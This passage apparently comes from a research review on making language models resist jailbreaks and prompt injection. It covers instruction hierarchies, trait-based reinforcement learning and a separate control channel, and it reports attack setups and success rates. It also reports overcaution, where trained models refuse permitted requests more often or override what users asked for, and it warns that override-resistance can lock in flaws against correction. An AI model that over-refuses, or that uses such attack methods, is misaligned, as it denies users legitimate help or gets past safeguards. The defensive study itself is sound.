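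That may also explain why the study's results differ from those of RePS. Wu and colleagues trained vectors for their effect on answers, after an extensive search for good settings, and used them to suppress simple features that a program can check, whereas refusing harmful requests is a broader behaviour. Neither study tried the other's vectors on its own task, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the attribute.

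Fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of DPO's protection. Compliance with jailbreak A rose by 40.9 points, the largest increase for any method, and Guan and colleagues stress how far DPO's safety can degrade. However, the untreated model's compliance also rose by 32.4 points, so most of the increase was not specific to DPO. DPO kept most of its advantage over the untreated model, which shrank from 38.4 to 29.9 points on jailbreak A and from 27.1 to 24.5 points on jailbreak B. Even so, a model that complies with 43.6% of jailbroken requests is not safe. Anyone who adapts a model after safety training, even just to teach it a house style, needs to repeat the adversarial test.

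Flow steering came second against both jailbreaks, but it refused harmless requests more often than any other method and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 65.9% to 61.6%. With a small amount of carefully filtered data, it could match or beat DPO, but DPO kept improving as the data grew. The tests used small models and fixed attacks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a large commercial model would fare against a persistent adversary.

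### Decoding-time methods

Methods that reweight next-token probabilities have had few adversarial tests. In principle, they have the same protection as a steering vector, because a user cannot switch off software that runs between the model and the sampling step. But the user's text can still affect the probabilities and scores that the software uses.

Mu and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance made models follow their system prompts better in tests that included conflicting and adversarial users. Like Drift, this method amplifies a contrast between prompts. It runs the model with and without the system prompt and multiplies the difference in logits by *λ*. A *λ* of 1 gives the model's ordinary output.

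Suppose a system prompt asking for formality normally raises the logit of a formal word by 2, and an adversarial message cuts this increase to 0.5. With *λ* at 3, guidance brings it back to 1.5. But if the message makes the model ignore the system prompt completely, the increase is zero at any value of *λ*. Guidance should therefore help most against attacks that weaken an instruction without cancelling it.

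In *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a related contrast between two learned prompts, one that promotes safe answers and one that promotes harmful ones. Across seven open models, the share of harmless responses rose from 71.4% with an ordinary safety prompt to 92.4% with this method. The requests in these main tests were plainly harmful, with no attempt to disguise them or override the defence. The jailbreak tests appear only in an appendix to the extended version.

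Huang and colleagues likewise say they developed DeAL, the look-ahead search described earlier, partly because safety-trained models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. On Dolly, 83% of its answers to harmful questions were harmless, but a developer can't assume that rate would hold against someone who adapts to the defence. DeAL's reward model takes the text it scores as input, so an adversary may be able to mislead it as well as the language model. A thorough test would show the adversary the replies of the complete system, including the search, and use a separate judge to determine whether the final answers are harmful.

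## Making control harder to override

An airline's rules for its customer-service bot and a customer's attempt to break them reach the model as the same kind of text. A developer can make the rules harder to override by training the model to rank instructions by who sent them, by rewarding traits that should hold whatever the prompt asks for, or by giving the control signal its own path into the network. These methods require very different changes to training. Ranking needs a short extra round of training, and OpenAI's work on traits changed 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A separate path has to be in place when pre-training begins.

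### Ranking instructions by source

Researchers call an order of priority like OpenAI's an instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues express it as a process of elimination that starts with the system message and works down to the output of tools. If *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the set of responses still allowed and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the set that the next source's instructions allow, then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

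Suppose the system message requires English, and the user asks for a reply in French of under 50 words. The language instructions conflict, so the model keeps to English. Read literally, the formula would also discard the word limit, because it treats all the user's instructions as one set. A developer would normally want the model to apply the formula to each instruction separately and reply in English in under 50 words.

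Guo and colleagues built a training dataset, IH-Challenge, that teaches this rule through reinforcement learning:

1. A language model writes a task with a high-priority instruction, a gap for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the response. The researchers test each program on sample responses that should pass or fail.
2. During training, a second model without safety training writes a message for the gap that tries to make the first model break the rule. It tries the message out, sees whether the attack worked, and revises it a limited number of times.
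3. The model being trained generates several responses to the final message. The program scores them, and training reinforces the ones that pass.

The program checks responses against only the high-priority instruction, so it stays valid whatever the attacking model writes. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so a failure shows that the model handled the conflict badly rather than that it lacked a skill.

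To discourage excessive refusals, Guo and colleagues added tasks in which a permitted request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. In one, the high-priority message gives the model a password but says the password is not confidential.

They trained GPT-5 mini this way, mixing in a few ordinary tasks to preserve its other abilities. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

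| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Instructions hidden in tool output, OpenAI's internal test | 44 | 100 |
| Instructions hidden in tool output, CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83 | 83 |

The gain on hidden instructions was much larger on OpenAI's own fixed set of attacks than on the public benchmark, although the public benchmark left less room for improvement.

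A tougher test used 127 paid testers, who could revise their attacks after each reply and shared a bonus of about $510 for breaking a given type of task. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task with the trained model (52, up from 33). When a second copy of the trained model also checked each response, their success rate fell to 7.1%. The task types were the same as in training, so the result shows resistance to new attacks on familiar rules, while the other benchmarks provide evidence about unfamiliar ones.

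The trained model was still vulnerable. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate started low but rose throughout training. Checking the responses slowed the rise but did not stop it.

### Reasoning about which instruction wins

Open models can learn the same skill from far fewer examples. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, built 7,192 examples from prompts whose system message sets a checkable constraint, such as highlighting at least eight sections. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages to conflict with that constraint, for example by asking for no special formatting. The researchers then trained reasoning models with GRPO and added a reminder to the system prompt to think about how the two messages relate and to give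 the system message precedence.

The table shows the percentage scores on the conflict portion of IHEval, a separate benchmark:

| Model | Reasoning, no reminder | Reminder only | Reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

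Training raised the scores of the four smaller models by 17 to 23 points. On the newest and largest model, the reminder alone added 20 points, and training added only 1.5 more. A developer with a recent model should therefore try the reminder first.

Training Qwen3 8B on the same number of examples without any conflicts brought its score to 54.0%, so nearly half of the improvement came from practice at following constraints. Training with random rewards lowered the score to 41.1%, below the score with the reminder alone.

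In Zheng and colleagues' tests, supervised training on a larger model's reasoning resolved conflicts about as well as reinforcement learning, scoring 62.4% to 66.4% compared with 63.5%, but it damaged other skills. On a maths benchmark, the supervised versions scored 75.8% to 85.8%, while the reinforcement learning version scored 94.2%. Their conclusion that supervised training did worse than reinforcement learning therefore holds for the overall balance of abilities but not for resolving conflicts.

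The skill also carried over to safety rules that the training data never mentioned. With such rules in the system prompt, Qwen3 8B complied with 41.3% of disguised harmful requests, down from 64.1%, and answered 97.6% of harmless ones, down from 99.2%. These attacks came from fixed test sets. Zheng and colleagues leave tests with automated attacks, which adapt to the model, to future work.

Two papers from 2026 extend training to more kinds of conflict between instructions. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) separates a task's goal from the constraints on how to carry it out. Two goals conflict when, for example, the system prompt asks for a translation of whatever the user writes and the user asks for a poem. Chen and colleagues found no such conflicts in the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA. Adding them helped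 Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B follow the hierarchy better on realistic tasks outside the training data.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels instead of two: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, that user's messages, and data or tool output. Any two levels can conflict, so the model has to learn from the training data which level takes priority in each of the ten possible pairs.

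### Rewarding broad traits

Ranking determines whose instruction the model follows, but it gives no guidance when nobody with higher priority has addressed the matter. A developer who wants the model to stay truthful or cautious in such cases can reward those traits directly. OpenAI published a study of this approach, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model combined these traits and domains to write realistic conversations in which good behaviour takes judgement, each with its own scoring criteria. In one, a warehouse director wants robots' status lights made brighter within 50 minutes, which would require a risky software update. The criteria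 reward a reversible plan that limits the update to a few robots.

These conversations replaced 5% of the usual data in a reinforcement learning run. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

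The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas the trait reward improved seven. Even when all the trait conversations were about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of whether it cheats on programming tasks.

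To test resistance, the researchers began each conversation with a prompt that described a persona. One persona gave misleading medical guidance and another gave prohibited responses about mental health, while a third was careful and safety-conscious. The scores are averages over five health evaluations on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Prompt | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
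| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health persona | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait-trained model retained 74% of its score under the harmful medical persona and 93% under the mental-health one, compared with 36% and 47% for the baseline. All the personas were fixed texts, so the test does not measure how well the model would resist someone who revises a prompt after seeing its replies.

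Jagadeesh and colleagues also conclude that the model stayed steerable in beneficial directions, because the helpful persona raised both models' scores by about 0.09. But that persona asked for the careful, uncertainty-aware answers that the training had rewarded. The result shows that a prompt can push the model further in that direction, but not whether an operator could make it blunter or briefer. Results on a general test of instruction following are somewhat reassuring, since the score rose from 16.4% to 17.6% and the confidence interval for the change (−3.5 to +5.9 points) rules out a large loss.

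When the researchers fine-tuned the models to give bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on general alignment questions also fell less than the comparison model's, by 0.07 rather than 0.46. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

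Reinforcement learning with a moral reward can make a model harder to corrupt but worse at moral judgement. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* tested language-model agents trained this way. In Gemma 2 27B, the training cut the average damage from five persona attacks to about a fifth of its previous level, but lowered accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, by about 11 points.

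### A partial replication

OpenAI has not released its training data or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the main results in December with open models and their own data. They trained low-rank adapters with 100 steps of GRPO, generating 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 in all.

On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, training improved the traits in domains it had not covered, raised scores on alignment benchmarks, and made the model more robust to adversarial personas. The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and Inkling 2 Small.

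Samyani and Jozdien suggest two reasons, neither tested yet. Their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to improve these models, and newer models may have had less room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the second reason, since trait scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 without this intervention. Better conversations could solve the first problem, but if the second reason is correct, the method will add less to each new generation of models. So far, the effect has appeared clearly in OpenAI's own experiment and in one of three open models, and that model also came from OpenAI.

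### A control channel that text cannot write to

Both kinds of training either put the control signal in the same stream of text as the adversary's words or store the trait in weights that the text can still influence. Castillo and colleagues instead separate control from text during pre-training. Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has a second input for descriptions of the text it should produce, and user messages cannot enter that input.

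The argument for this design starts with what an ordinary language model has to infer. Let *f* be a feature of the text, such as being formal or casual. A model that sees only the preceding text has to work out the feature from it:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_f p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{<t})$$

The second factor is the model's estimate of what kind of text it is continuing, which anyone who writes part of the text can shift. Suppose "gonna" has a 10% chance of coming next in casual text and a 0.1% chance in formal text. If the model gives a 95% probability that the text is formal, the overall probability of "gonna" is 0.6%. An adversary who adds enough slang to lower that estimate to 20% raises the probability of "gonna" to 8%.

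A model that receives *f* as an input uses *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *y*<sub><*t*</sub>, *f*) directly. With *f* set to formal, the model doesn't have to estimate *f* from the text, so an adversary can't raise the probability of "gonna" above 0.1% by shifting that estimate. The adversary's text is still part of *y*<sub><*t*</sub>, though, so slang in it might raise the probability somewhat.

Earlier work had labelled pre-training text in simpler ways. According to Castillo and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked passages as good or bad, and MeCo (2025) supplied metadata. MANCELLE-3B uses a much larger vocabulary and changes it from passage to passage:

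1. The researchers cut the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens.
2. They ran each segment through Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder and recorded which features were active. After filtering the autoencoder's 65,536 features and grouping similar ones, they had 844 units, each with a description in plain language.
3. An encoder takes in a list of units that are present in the next segment and others that are absent. The main network reads the encoder's output while it predicts the text. Nothing passes in the other direction.
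4. The main network also learns to predict the units of the following segment, so the model can choose its own settings when nobody supplies them.

The units come from the very segment that the model is about to predict, so they leak information about it. Castillo and colleagues do this on purpose. If *C* is the preceding text, *Y* the next segment and *F* its units, the lowest achievable prediction loss falls from *H*(*Y* | *C*) to *H*(*Y* | *C*, *F*), where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty. The difference,

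$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

is what the model gains by using the channel. If the preceding text already made the next segment obvious, the gain would be small and the model could learn to ignore the units. The researchers therefore spliced the documents so that earlier text was a poorer guide to what followed.

After pre-training, users can steer the model in two ways. They can compare the units in texts with and without a concept, as difference in means does with activations. Or they can convert a one-sentence description of the concept into units, which takes no more effort than writing a prompt.

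### How well the channel held

Castillo and colleagues compared the channel with prompting on two much stronger models, and with two versions of Pythia 2.8B trained to follow steering requests in the prompt. They tested the two adversaries described in the previous section, one that revises its text and one trained with reinforcement learning, and added a third that could use the model's internals to optimise artificial input tokens.

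| Steering method | Concept score kept, revised text | Concepts broken, trained adversary | Concept score kept, optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, units from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| MANCELLE-3B, units from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, trained on instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33–42% |
| Pythia, trained on lists of settings | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompting | 26% | – | about half or less |
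| SmolLM3 3B, prompting | 19% | – | about half or less |

The Pythia model trained on instructions came within a few points of MANCELLE-3B against revised text. Training on steered conversations therefore provides much of the protection against a weak adversary, even without a separate channel. MANCELLE-3B held up better against the stronger, trained adversary, which left 35 of its steered concepts working and 26 of the Pythia model's, although the Pythia model had started with ten more.

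The best evidence that the channel itself is responsible comes from a smaller experiment. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version with the channel and a 399-million-parameter model without it, using the same data and recipe. After the attacks on the input, the version with the channel had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2, while the other model scored at most 0.83.

An adversary who can change more than the model's input can still defeat the channel. In one test, the adversary also optimised a set of embeddings that feed into 14 layers, and removed most of the steering. Adding vectors to the activations weakened the channel about as much as it weakened other steering methods. The channel therefore suits a hosted model better than one whose weights anyone can download. Another possible weakness is that steering blends the requested units with units the model predicts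 from the text, and an adversary might be able to manipulate the predicted units. Castillo and colleagues expect that this would require access to the model's internals.

MANCELLE-3B is also a weak model by current standards. It answered 35.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5 3B. It scored 14% on programming problems, compared with 69% for Qwen2.5. Castillo and colleagues attribute the small deficit against Pythia to training on the same 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten times. They repeated the data to save compute on labelling, which still took 5% to 10% of the compute budget. Labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as the pre-training.

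The most important gap for models trained with reinforcement learning is that MANCELLE-3B was never trained that way. Its later training was entirely supervised. A reward that doesn't depend on the channel might teach the model to ignore it. LambdaMix's settings had almost no effect unless training paired each one with its own reward, and the same may be true of the channel. If so, a developer would have to vary the units during reinforcement learning and reward the model for following them.

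Less expensive designs try to add some separation to existing models instead of pre-training one from scratch. Castillo and colleagues mention ASIDE, which transforms the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions, and a 2026 method that gives the system prompt its own attention layers and keeps the original network frozen.

### When the model resists its legitimate user

A model has to block unwanted steering while still responding to someone entitled to change the setting, and each of these approaches can fail at that.

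When Guo and colleagues left out the training tasks that penalise refusals, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for correctly handling permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with those tasks included, training made the model worse in ordinary chat, where users weren't attempting attacks. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

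Reasoning seems to help a model tell disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to rank instructions, with and without reasoning first. The version without reasoning complied with fewer disguised harmful requests (27.6% against 41.3%), but it also answered fewer harmless ones (77.6% against 97.6%).

A hierarchy also settles conflicts by rank, regardless of who is right. If an operator's system prompt requires English and a customer can read only Spanish, a well-trained model will answer in English. The five-level scheme also ranks a user's settings above that user's messages. Someone who chose "formal" in a menu and later asks for a casual reply would get a formal one, unless the developer treats the new message as a change to the setting.

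Trait training builds preferences into the weights, so an operator cannot rewrite them. In one of Jagadeesh and colleagues' examples, a user whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definite cause, not a list of possibilities. The baseline model replies that it is hay fever. The trait-trained model replies that hay fever is by far the most likely cause, but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. Many doctors would prefer this second reply, but the user had asked for a definite answer. The trait-trained model also refused more often in everyday chats (2.7% compared with 1.5%), a small absolute increase that nearly doubles the number of users who are refused.

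The operator of a model with a control channel decides who can set the channel's units. If the operator keeps the channel private, they can hold a tone or topic in place whatever the user writes, even if the user's request is reasonable. If the operator lets users set some of the units, users get firmer control than a prompt would give them, and a web page that the model reads would have difficulty overriding it.

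Resistance to override also protects whatever behavior a developer has trained in, good or bad. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could adapt their method to make a model disregard its higher-priority instructions, and Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in undesirable personas. A later prompt would be less able to correct a mistake in the instruction hierarchy or in a trained trait.

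Some evidence suggests that a model can keep a firm default and still respond to instructions to depart from it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* examined Llama 3.1 models that had almost completely lost the ability to argue for a viewpoint other than their default, or to recognise which of two answers matched a given viewpoint. A small amount of supervised training on recognition alone raised both abilities from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their default views. The paper does not claim that the models lost the ability to argue for other viewpoints because they lost recognition.

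A developer can check for both properties by pairing every adversarial test with a version in which the request is permitted. Guo and colleagues did this with tests in which users try to extract a secret, by changing the high-priority instruction so that revealing the secret was allowed. On one such benchmark, TensorTrust, resistance to users who contradicted the system message rose from 86% to 94%, while correct handling of the permitted version fell from 91% to 90%. For an attribute such as tone, a developer could send the same request for a casual reply under two system prompts, one that forbids a casual tone and one that leaves tone to the user.
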